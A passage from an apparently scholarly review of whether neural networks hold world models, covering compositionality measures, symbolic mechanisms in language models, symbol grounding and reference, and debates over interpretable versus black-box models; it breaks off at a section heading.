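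Under this proposal, representations that are all called "models" differ in how explicit they are. In the Sokoban agent, the direction of the next push is very explicit, because it can be read from a single number at the relevant square. In the Othello network, "mine" and "theirs" are more explicit than "black" and "white", which take more computation to read. The transition probabilities in Richens's theorem can be recovered but may not be explicit, because a researcher needs many questions to extract a single one.

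Easy access to information can't be the whole definition of a model-based representation, because a table of Q-values makes the value of each action explicit but contains no model of the environment. The definition also has to specify which information must be easy to access. The natural candidates are the states of the thing being modeled and the ways they change.

### What each view would accept

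The four views of the difference between model-based and model-free representations judge these results differently.

| Result | Answers new questions | Built from symbols | Mirrors its subject | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello network, random games | Some | Open | Yes, for the board | Not applicable |
| Sokoban agents | Yes, within the puzzle | Open | Yes | Model-free |
| Street network, shortest routes | No | No | No | Not applicable |
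| Orbit network | Not about forces | No | Positions only | Not applicable |
| Agent covered by the theorem | Yes, about actions | Not settled | Not settled | Either |
| MuZero | Near its own policy | No | Partly | Model-based |

For Pearl and Darwiche, the most informative results come from testing a network on situations outside its training. The Sokoban agent passes when it finds a way round a new wall, and the street network fails when a detour takes it off its usual routes. They might still doubt that the Othello network has built a model, because it gives sensible answers about impossible boards only after a researcher has edited its activations, and it can answer only one kind of question. *Map Users and Mapmakers* cautions that a system can use a model well without being able to acquire another, so success in any one of these domains doesn't establish a general ability to build models.

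Someone who thinks models are made of symbols would look for separate, reusable parts in a network and rules that apply to all of them. The marks for directions in the Sokoban network look like evidence of this, since the same weights extend a route on any square. But the marks are continuous quantities that grow and fade, and a probe built to sort them into five classes would do so whether or not the network processes those classes as distinct.

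The structural view has the clearest support. In the Sokoban agent, neighbouring positions in the activations stand for neighbouring squares, the weights link those positions in the way a push links the squares, and the agent's success depends on this correspondence. This meets Shea's conditions. By contrast, the street network's activations identify the current corner well but represent the relations between corners wrongly. A probe for single states would have missed this error, so anyone who claims to have found a map also has to test the connections.

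The Sokoban agents are usually labelled model-free, but Moerland and colleagues count reversible access to the environment's dynamics as a model. A trained network that extends a route, meets a wall and tries another route before moving seems to have some access of this kind. If so, a model-free algorithm has produced an agent that is model-based by their definition.

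## Whether learned networks have discrete parts that recombine

The Othello and Sokoban experiments left open whether a network's states consist of separate parts that recombine, as the words of a sentence do. This is hard to settle partly because researchers don't agree on what would count as evidence. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) observed that researchers mean different things when they call a network compositional and test for it in many different ways.

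A 2024 survey by McCurdy and colleagues asked language researchers to rate a definition of "compositional behaviour" as a system's tendency to get an input right when it gets the input's parts right. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, object that this definition ignores what the system was trained on. A network that can translate "red", "bicycle" and "red bicycle" may have combined the two words, or it may have been trained on the whole phrase thousands of times.

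### Rebuilding a code from its parts

Instead of testing behaviour, one can measure the representations themselves. The method that Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed requires a known breakdown of each input, such as "blue" and "triangle" for a picture of a blue triangle. The researcher chooses a rule for combining codes, such as addition, and a measure δ of the distance between them. An algorithm then searches for one code per part, so that the combined codes come as close as possible to the network's own. The average remaining distance is the tree reconstruction error:

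TRE = (1/n) Σ δ(f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ))

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's code for input xᵢ, and f̂(dᵢ) is the code built from the parts in its breakdown dᵢ.

Suppose a network represents each picture by a single number: 3 for a blue square, 5 for a blue triangle, 6 for a green square and 8 for a green triangle. Setting blue to 1, green to 4, square to 2 and triangle to 4 reproduces all four codes by addition, so the error is zero. If the code for the green triangle were 12, no four numbers would reproduce all the codes, and the average error would be at least 1.

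The result depends on fixing the combination rule in advance. Andreas proves that if any rule is allowed and no two inputs have the same breakdown, some rule always brings the error to zero, because a rule can just list the network's code for each combination. This is Newman's objection applied to combination rules instead of relations. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies the measure to phrases in language models, but it fixes the parts' codes, which it takes from the language model, and searches a limited class of functions for the rule.

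A low error can also mean that a network represents very little. If it gave every picture the code 6, setting each part to 3 would fit perfectly. Andreas saw something similar in a network trained to recognise visual concepts, such as "digit 8 on a black background", from two example images. The error was low at the start, when the codes barely distinguished one input from another. It rose as the network learned, then fell again as the codes came to carry less information about the images. The later fall is consistent with the network discarding irrelevant detail and organising the rest by attribute, but a low error alone wouldn't establish this, because the error was also low at the start.

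### A short description in symbols

*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by also measuring how much a representation expresses and how complicated the combination rule is. Its definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

Let Z be the list of vectors that a network computes for many inputs. They assume that the shortest program for Z describes each vector by a sequence of symbols, turns the sequences into vectors by a rule f, and then corrects any errors. The symbols aren't words of a human language but whatever compresses the vectors best. With W for the list of sequences and p for the probabilities that let the program store common sequences briefly, the compositionality of Z is

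C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W) = [K(p) + K(W | p) + K(f) + K(Z | W, f)] / [K(f) + K(Z | W, f)]

The score is high when the whole representation takes a long program to describe but the mapping from symbols to vectors is simple.

Suppose there are ten symbols and every sequence has three of them, which allows 1,000 sequences. The network processes 10,000 inputs, and each vector takes 300 bits. Storing the sequences takes about 10 bits per input, or 100,000 bits in total. If the vectors have nothing in common, f must be a table of 1,000 vectors, which takes 300,000 bits. Ignoring the small terms, the score is 400,000/300,000, or about 1.3. If each vector instead consists of three 100-bit pieces, one for each symbol, f needs only ten pieces, or 1,000 bits, and the score is 101,000/1,000 = 101.

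A network that gives every input the same vector gets a low score, because there is almost nothing to describe. A network whose vectors vary smoothly also gets a low score, because sequences of symbols can only approximate the vectors and the corrections take up space. This definition therefore makes discreteness part of compositionality, whereas they are separate properties in the 2019 list. Smolensky's tensor products could still score well because, although they are made of continuous numbers, a finite set of fillers and roles generates them.

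Elmoznino and colleagues first computed the score for artificial representations whose generating rules they knew. The score rose as sequences got longer, and fell when a symbol's contribution depended on its neighbours or when a grammar needed more rules. An older measure, which checks whether similar sequences have similar vectors, fell as sequences got longer, when it should have risen.

A simpler version of the compositionality score, in which the symbols are given, can be used on more realistic data. In one test, two neural networks learned to communicate, one describing an object and the other picking it out. After ordinary training, their messages scored 1, the lowest possible, which means they were an arbitrary code. Periodically resetting the networks and teaching them the previous generation's messages produced a more compositional language. The review *Deep Learning Agents and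 the Emergence of Compositional Languages* also finds that resetting the listener is effective, perhaps because it favours languages that are quick to learn, but warns that the field relies on small networks and simple environments. In another test, captions in English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese received similar scores, assuming that all five languages are equally expressive.

In these tests, the symbols came from outside the representation. Finding out whether a trained network's activations have parts of their own would also require a search for the best symbols. An exact search is impossible in practice, and Elmoznino and colleagues outlined an approximate method but did not carry it out.

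### What the common benchmarks test

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerned how a mind represents its thoughts, but Vegner and colleagues point out that most of the tests it inspired examine only behaviour. Success on these tests is evidence of recombinable parts only if nothing simpler could produce it. Psychologists have had the same problem with animals. In one test of whether animals understand "same" and "different", they have to match a pair of identical shapes with another identical pair. Some species passed by responding to how varied each set of items was, which does not require comparing relations.

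To judge how much a test demands, Vegner and colleagues use three levels that Hadley proposed in 1994:

- *Weak systematicity* is the ability to handle new combinations of words when each word keeps to positions it had in training. After "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", the learner can handle "Mary loves John".
- *Quasi-systematicity* extends this to sentences that contain other sentences.
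- *Strong systematicity* is the ability to handle words in positions they never had in training.

SCAN, a benchmark that Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, tests whether a network can translate commands into actions. "Jump opposite left" becomes two left turns and a jump. The benchmark has 13 words and 20,910 commands. In the easiest version, researchers withhold commands at random for testing. Even if they withhold 98% of them, each simple command in the test occurs in training about eight times, on average, as part of longer commands, so the test probably requires only weak systematicity. Another version tests commands that need longer action sequences than any in training. In the hardest version, the network sees a word such as "run" only on its own in training, and is then tested on commands like "run twice and jump". This version is meant to test strong systematicity, but other researchers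 have argued that a network can do well on SCAN with simple modelling tricks and no structured representations.

A network that gives wrong answers may also have parts that recombine, but a later component can't use them. Building in separate parts doesn't guarantee success either. In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) tested question-answering systems with a component for each word, connected according to the grammar of the text. One system implemented the components as neural networks and the other as quantum circuits. Their scores were within 5% of each other on two kinds of test, but differed by at least 10% on systematicity.

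In 2023, Lake and Baroni showed that training can make a large difference to how well a network recombines words. They used meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks and so learns how to learn new ones. The meanings of the words changed from task to task, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising them. Russin and colleagues argue that ordinary training on large amounts of text can work in a similar way, which could explain how language models learn to recombine words without special tasks.

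### Variables inside a language model

Studies of a network's activations can help distinguish recombination from shortcuts. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined Llama3-70B, an open language model from 2024, on a task with two patterns. In an ABA pattern the last word repeats the first, as in "lamp fig lamp", and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. The model sees two complete examples and has to finish a third, such as "salt kite". The words are random, so associations between them don't help, but the model still gets 95% right.

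Yang and colleagues traced the answers to three groups of attention heads. An attention head is a transformer component that copies information from selected earlier positions in the text to the current one.

1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words in each example and represent the last one by its role, A or B.
2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the examples to predict which role comes next.
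3. In the later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

The last step resembles what a computer program does when it looks up the value of a variable.

To test this account, the researchers copied activations from one run of the language model into another. For example, one run contains "lamp fig lamp" and ends with "salt kite", and another contains "fig lamp lamp" and ends with "kite salt". Both three-word examples end with "lamp", but it has the role A in the first run and B in the second. The right answer is "salt" in both runs. If the heads pass on only a word, copying their outputs from the second run into the first should not change the answer. If they pass on a role, the model should now apply the ABB pattern to "salt kite" and answer "kite". For the first two groups of heads, copying the outputs pushed the model towards "kite", which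 was wrong in both original runs.

The heads were also necessary. When the researchers disabled them one by one, starting with those with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Disabling the least relevant heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all of them were disabled.

However, the roles are not completely abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still carry some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logical form is the same. One would expect this kind of error if, as in Smolensky's account, a network only approximates applying a rule.

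### Why the variables appear

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on a similar task to find out what produces such mechanisms. They averaged the activations at the last word of many ABA examples to get a vector e_A, and did the same with ABB examples to get e_B. Then they changed the activations z at that position in a new ABA example:

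z ← z − e_A + e_B

If the network represents the role separately from the word, this should make it follow the ABB pattern. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it follows that pattern exactly.

| What varied in training | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words | Close to 100% |
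| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

With only 200 examples, the networks failed to generalise. In other cases, they gave the right answers without using roles. In one experiment, some words appeared only as A and others only as B, so a network could succeed by memorising whether each word was an A or a B. As the share of these words rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy on ordinary tests stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. When the researchers then swapped the two groups of words, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with much larger vocabularies did not.

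The design of the network mattered much less. A plain stack of layers with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as much training. Varied data therefore seems to favour separate roles, much as random games favoured a consistent board in Othello. When the role and the word always appear together, training does little to separate them.

These networks were trained on one small task at a time and reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found. They developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the pattern differently, by gradually rotating the activations until the right word was in position for output. It is also unclear how the network without attention represents the roles.

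### Sentences as sums of bound parts

Many interpretability methods treat a representation as a sum of vectors, one for each feature. If the features are just words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum, which doesn't show who is chasing whom. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, therefore argue that researchers need to know how a network combines its features as well as what those features are.

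Smolensky's tensor products were a proposal for how networks could do this. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a group that includes Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at something similar on their own. They fit a formula of the form

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

to the vectors that a trained network produces. The fillers fᵢ might be letters and the roles rᵢ their places in a list, while W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. The researchers then discard the network's own vector, insert the one from the formula, and let the rest of the network continue.

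The formula is quite restrictive. If the roles are positions counted from the left, the vectors for lists of letters must satisfy

v(QMZ) − v(QS) + v(VS) = v(VMZ)

because the subtraction removes Q from first place and S from second, and the addition puts V in first place and S back in second. A network could easily violate this.

In networks trained to reverse lists of up to six letters, substituting the formula's vectors left at least 99.98% of the outputs completely correct, provided that each role specified a letter's position from both ends. Roles that counted only from the left worked poorly, and giving all letters the same role worked very poorly. A single role was enough when the task was to sort letters alphabetically, where their original order didn't matter. The number of adjustable parameters doesn't fully explain these results, because a scheme that identified each position by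 the neighbouring letters did worse with 729 roles than the scheme that counted from both ends did with 21.

McCoy and colleagues found the same kind of structure in seven open language models, mostly by analysing the vector at the full stop that ends a sentence or list. They could also edit the parts separately. When they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's in the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the language model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula even worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject when the researchers had fitted it only to sentences in which "scientist" had other roles. If the models had stored "scientist as subject" as a single unit, unrelated to "scientist as object", the researchers would have had no way to predict the vectors for these new sentences.

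This is good evidence that the vectors are functionally compositional in van Gelder's sense, since researchers can exchange their parts and predict the result. It is weaker evidence about which roles a network uses, because the researchers chose the roles, and a richer role scheme will also fit a network that uses a simpler one. They don't claim that the network computes tensor products to produce its vectors.

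### Discrete codes and sparse codes

Words are already discrete, so a formula built from a list of words can't show whether a network benefits from discrete codes. Images vary more smoothly, and engineers can choose to encode them discretely or continuously. *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Meyer, White and Machado, 2023) compares these options in small grid worlds that an agent sees as pixels. In one, the agent has to pick up a key and open a door to reach its goal.

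In one study, networks learned to compress each image into a code from which another network could reconstruct it. One version produced continuous vectors. Another produced discrete codes by replacing each part of the code with the nearest entry in a learned list, which limited the number of possible codes. World models then learned to predict how an action changes the code. They were better at predicting rare events, such as picking up a key, when the codes were discrete. But this advantage disappeared once the world models were large enough to learn the environment almost perfectly.

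A comparison of two discrete codes shows that the advantage did not come from discreteness itself. Suppose the list has four entries and an image matches the third. The program can pass on the entry itself, perhaps (0.7, −1.2, 0.4, 2.1), or it can pass on the entry's place in the list as (0, 0, 1, 0), which is called a one-hot code. Both codes carry the same information, but world models trained on one-hot codes were far more accurate. Meyer and colleagues attribute the benefit to one-hot codes being sparse, meaning mostly zeros, and binary. They didn't test these two features separately.

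Agents trained without a world model showed a similar pattern. The researchers rearranged the walls and objects at long intervals and measured the average reward that an agent collected in each layout:

| Type of code | World with walls to cross | World with a key and door |
|---|---|---|
| Dense and continuous | 382 | 866 |
| Sparse and continuous | 574 | 1,033 |
| Discrete and one-hot | 674 | 1,324 |

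Making the code sparse while keeping it continuous produced roughly two thirds of the total improvement in the first world and over a third in the second. A grid world should suit discrete codes particularly well because every object in it occupies exactly one square.

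## Whether the internal states of a network refer to things in the world

Researchers can swap the parts of some network states and predict the result, but this doesn't establish that the parts stand for anything outside the text. For example, one part of the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" corresponds to the word "doctor", but the "referential" property on the 2019 list requires a link to doctors themselves.

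### Why symbols need help too

Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) raised the problem for classical programs, asking how their symbols could have a meaning of their own that is not "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). Harnad compared this to learning Chinese, with no other language to start from, using a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more unknown signs and never to the things they refer to.

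A hand-built knowledge base is in the same position. In the railway program, "Dijon" stands for the town because a programmer chose the name and the staff read it that way. If the programmer replaced every station name with a random number, the program would still find the same routes. The same program could also represent water pipes with the same layout. Under the three-part test for symbols, a token must designate something, but here people supply the designation.

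Harnad's solution was to tie a basic set of symbols to perception. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes two kinds of non-symbolic representation that would do this. Iconic representations resemble what reaches the senses, and categorical ones keep only the features that identify a kind of thing. Once "horse" and "stripes" are tied to perception in this way, a system can build "zebra" by combining them. Coelho Mollo and Millière object in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that this ties one internal representation to another without explaining what makes the sensory one about horses.

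### Causes, functions and inferences

Philosophers have tried to explain reference without assuming an interpreter. On causal theories, a state refers to whatever reliably causes it, as smoke indicates fire. These theories have trouble explaining how a state could be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a state that dogs normally trigger and that a horse also triggers in poor light. Since both causes are reliable, the theory gives no obvious reason to count the horse as a mistake, and the state might mean "dog, or horse in poor light".

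Teleosemantic theories explain error by giving a state a function that depends on its history. A frog snaps at small black flying things, and the habit survived because those things were usually food. If the frog snaps at a flying speck of dirt, the state that caused the snap has failed to perform the function it was selected for. In Shea's account, states can also get functions from learning, which matters for neural networks because they have no evolutionary history.

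Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment is the standard difficulty for this approach. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of a living man. The duplicate talks and behaves as the man would, but its states have no history, so the approach implies that they refer to nothing.

A third family of theories explains meaning through inference. Anyone who draws the right conclusions from sentences with "and" fully understands the word, and part of understanding "bachelor" is inferring "unmarried". But people draw different conclusions from the same word. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, points out that the theory therefore needs a way to separate the inferences that belong to a concept from those that only reflect somebody's opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that many sets of inferences are coherent,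 so coherence alone doesn't determine which one fits the actual world.

### The octopus and two replies

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They take meaning to be a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and text contains only the expressions. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one speaker. Its replies may sound sensible, but it cannot connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts.

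In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus learns language only by intercepting people's messages. They predicted that it would fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult, but language models often answer such questions plausibly. Their main argument still holds, because a perfectly fluent octopus might have no link between the word "coconut" and actual coconuts. The argument is most convincing if reference requires direct contact, yet people refer to quarks and ancient cities without it. However, people learned some of their other words through contact, and the octopus learned none that way.

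Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) reply that words can inherit their reference from a language community. Someone who has only overheard the name "Ulan Bator" can ask where it is, and the question is about the Mongolian capital because the name traces back through other speakers to that city. A language model's use of the name traces back to the same speakers through its training text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the concern that an appeal to history can make reference look too thin. A program that prints names at random from an atlas also has a historical link to the cities, so the reply needs an account of what it takes to join the community. The reply also concerns the words a network produces, and gives no reason to think that any particular activation refers.

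Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) instead apply the inferential approach. They argue that meaning comes from the relations among internal states, and that language models capture important parts of it this way. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) responds that representations can be systematically related without having meaning. A person who reads "It is raining" can look out of the window, while a model that handles only text can only compare the sentence with other sentences. Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning depends on direct reference, so this objection doesn't refute them. But if they are right, a network can have meaningful states and still lack the property on the 2019 list.

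### What training can establish

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models do refer. They first separate five things that researchers call "grounding":

- *referential*: a representation connects to the thing it is about;
- *sensorimotor*: a word connects to representations of sights, sounds or movements;
- *relational*: a word connects to other words;
- *communicative*: two speakers settle on a shared understanding of what they are saying;
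- *epistemic*: a statement connects to a stored body of facts.

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other kinds connect representations to other representations. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they support. In their account of referential grounding, which combines causes and functions, a state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have favoured the state because it carries that information.

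Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, since the text they are trained on was written by people who perceive the world. Williams sees a serious difficulty here, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so a word's appearance in text is a poor sign that the thing is present.

The second condition is harder to meet, because next-word training rewards predicting the word that came next, whether or not the sentence was true. Chatbots, however, go through further training in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm makes the preferred kind more likely. If those people prefer accurate answers, training keeps internal states partly because they help produce true answers, and success then depends on how the world is.

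More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that in limited domains, next-word training can be enough for a network's states to refer to things in the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can sometimes work more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their main example is the Othello network. However, the games that a computer generated at random were never played on a physical board, so the network's states refer at most to positions in an abstract game.

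Grindrod (2024) objects to the argument from further training, finding it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that further training only has to give a language model's states a standard of success that involves the world. It doesn't have to explain why language models are impressive.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a harder objection, that next-word training produces states that represent which words occur together, and that further training shifts them towards representing what people believe. If everyone rating a model's answers thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". The objection is weaker when a program checks the results, as when training rewards code that runs correctly, because the reward then doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

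Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a network's internal states to refer to things in the world. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the body gives the model's internal states no new function. Training that adjusts a network according to whether a robot's movements work could give the network's states such a function.

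### A direction that tracks where cities are

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Llama-2, a family of language models, and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the probes accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places not used to train them. For places within New York City, the figure was only 36%.

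A network that represented only countries could produce a similar result, because a probe could learn to put every city at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld whole countries from the probes' training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places' predictions that landed closer to its true position than its own prediction. This share rose from 7% to 16% for places in withheld countries, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probes tended to put these countries in the right direction but at the wrong position, and Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as weak evidence that the network represents space.

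Suppose the value along one direction in a network's activations rises with a city's latitude. A causal theory also requires that the value for Oslo be high *because* Oslo is far north, through what people have written about it. Researchers could test whether the value depends on the texts by training small networks on texts that consistently place a city at the wrong latitude. If the value followed the texts, it would depend on them as the theory requires. But the result wouldn't settle whether the direction refers to Oslo's latitude or to what texts say about it, which is the same problem as in the case of the dog and the horse.

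On a theory of function, the direction represents latitude only if training kept it because it tracks latitude. Williams illustrates why this history matters by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. "Warsaw" is still the most likely next word, so a network trained only to predict text succeeds by producing it, while one trained to give true answers fails if it does the same. Word statistics can also differ from geography, since writers often mention London and New York together although an ocean separates them. To find out whether a network relies on its activations matching the real geography or the word statistics, Williams proposes adjusting them to fit one or the other more closely and comparing the effects on the network's success.

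Williams reports that Chen, Gan and colleagues ran part of such a test in 2023. Pushing activations away from a city's true coordinates made two language models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing activations closer made them slightly better. This is evidence that the models use the location information. But the researchers didn't test the activations' rival match with word statistics, and they scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had only learned to predict text.

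On this theory, even a complete set of such experiments would not be enough to show that a network's internal states refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained one. Every probe and intervention would give the same result in both networks, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained one refers, so a researcher would need the training records as well as the activations.

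Under the inferential theory, whether the direction means latitude depends on its role in the network's reasoning. If researchers raised its value for Rome, the network's answers about winter daylight there and whether Rome is north of Paris should change together. If only its answer about which country Rome is in changed, the direction's role would be too narrow for it to mean latitude. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, by contrast, none of these experiments is relevant to whether the word "Oslo" refers to Oslo.

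### Judging a model by its use

Pesonen proposes to stop treating reference as the basis of representation. At a dinner table, for example, someone can use a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show where Vilnius, Kaunas and Klaipėda are. The pepper mill represents Kaunas for these people and this purpose, provided that the arrangement lets them draw useful conclusions about the cities, and it would be pointless to ask whether it *really* does. On this pragmatist view, one judges a model by whether the inferences it supports are adequate for its user's purpose.

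Scientific models give the view much of its appeal. The Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey leave out most facts about the animals. Lotka derived them from chemistry and Volterra from mechanics, and economists later adopted them, so the equations alone don't determine their subject. Pesonen accepts that a model could hardly support many correct inferences without capturing something important about its subject, such as its causal structure, but accuracy matters only as far as the purpose requires.

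A scientist can declare what a model is about, but a mind can't give its models a subject this way, because it would need representations before it could declare anything. Pesonen proposes that the goal-directed activity in which an agent acquires and uses a mental model determines what the model is about. Pesonen is writing about minds, but the idea extends naturally to the Sokoban agent, whose marked routes concern the level it is trying to solve.

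Explaining reference by the correctness of a system's inferences is harder for a language model that answers questions about Kaunas than for an agent that has to travel there. An inference about Kaunas is correct or incorrect only if something already makes it about Kaunas, so the standard of correctness seems to presuppose reference. For the agent, arriving in the wrong town would count as an error. A system that only produces text has no such test of its own and may have to depend on its users for one.

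### What becomes of "referential"

If designation by people is enough for reference, the railway program's entries refer and the fitted formula's parameters don't, because nobody gave the parameters a meaning. This matches the usual classification, but the difference is mostly that somebody wrote the entries with stations in mind. A trained network's activations wouldn't refer either, however well they tracked the world. If reference can't depend on interpreters, the railway program's entries don't refer, and neither do those of any other hand-built knowledge base that depends on its readers, but the activations of a network trained for accuracy might.

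In Pesonen's view, a model's components have no interpretation until someone puts them together and uses them, so the components are not referential by themselves. Being referential then becomes part of what a model enables its user to infer, which is close to Pearl's and Darwiche's criterion. This view also conflicts with the first property on the list, "compositional", which derives the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts.

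Researchers can test whether a state tracks something across varied cases and whether changing the state changes the network's answers about that thing. A state that passes both tests may still not match a human concept. In a blog post on the vector grounding problem, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that networks may represent features of the world that people don't distinguish, because their training differs so much from human experience. A direction that researchers label "latitude" might track some mixture of latitude, climate and wealth, and the label would then mislead them about cities whose climate or wealth is unusual for their latitude.

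## Whether an explicit model makes a system transparent

Many people want explicit models because they expect to understand them. Leaving "interpretable" out of the definition of a model lets researchers test that expectation.

### The case for explicit models

Darwiche bases the case for explicit models on responsibility. If a diagnosis system recommends surgery, the patient and the doctor need to know why. A court needs to know why a self-driving car killed someone, or why a face recognition system led to a mistaken arrest. Darwiche argues that people can answer such questions with a model but not with a function. In the balloon machine, for example, a fitted function can't explain why the lever doesn't rise in proportion to the air.

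The "why" in the balloon question is about the world, while the "why" in the surgery question is about a program's reasons for its output. A program that derives its outputs from a model of the body could answer both kinds of question, because the derivation is the program's reason and, if the model is right, also explains the patient's condition. A function fitted to patient records doesn't provide such a derivation.

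Pearl values causal graphs because they let people inspect an analyst's assumptions. In the pavement network, the only arrow into "slippery" comes from "wet". By leaving out an arrow from "season", the analyst assumes that the season affects slipperiness only through wetness. People can object to this assumption from their experience of walking on ice. Data can also refute it, since the graph implies that wet pavements are equally slippery in every season. Pearl adds that economists, who write their assumptions as equations, lack this simple way to find out which ones they can test.

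Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models from the start when a decision seriously affects someone's life. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS does, and a judge could see at once what the rules leave out.

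Rudin also objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler program that imitates it. ProPublica's journalists fitted a simple formula to COMPAS's scores, found that the formula depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula can imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. Rudin adds that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original, which would make the original unnecessary. Their outputs would be the same, but two programs with the same outputs can differ greatly in how easy they are to read. For example, a network with thousands of weights might compute only a majority vote. Rudin would count that network as interpretable, but somebody would first have to discover the simpler description.

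Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate than black boxes, at least for data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on fixed data. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data. But interpretable models are sometimes less accurate. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. The black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the additive model. Explanations of the black box preserved most of what the additive model would have revealed, so in this case a user would have lost little by choosing the black box.

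### Three things a person might understand

A person can understand a system in one respect and not in another. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three senses of transparency:

- *simulatability*: a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time;
- *decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp;
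- *algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training algorithm, for example well enough to prove that it will reach a single solution.

Researchers still use this division, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by it.

An explicit model isn't necessarily simulatable. A decision tree that is 20 questions deep can have a million end points, although a single prediction takes only 20 answers. Lipton concludes that deep trees and long lists of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Similarly, a passenger using the railway program can confirm that a suggested route takes 95 minutes by adding up the stored running times, but would have to repeat the search to confirm that no other route is quicker.

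Explicit models look strongest on decomposability, but a clearly labelled part can still mislead readers about causes. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. Lipton also describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide who needs urgent care would have put them in danger. A doctor who could read the model might notice the strange figure for asthma, but would need to know about hospital practice to explain it.

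Linear models have more algorithmic transparency than deep networks, because training a linear model provably leads to one solution. Algorithmic transparency does not apply to handwritten models. Lipton says that humans have none of these forms of transparency, though they can give reasons for their decisions afterwards.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

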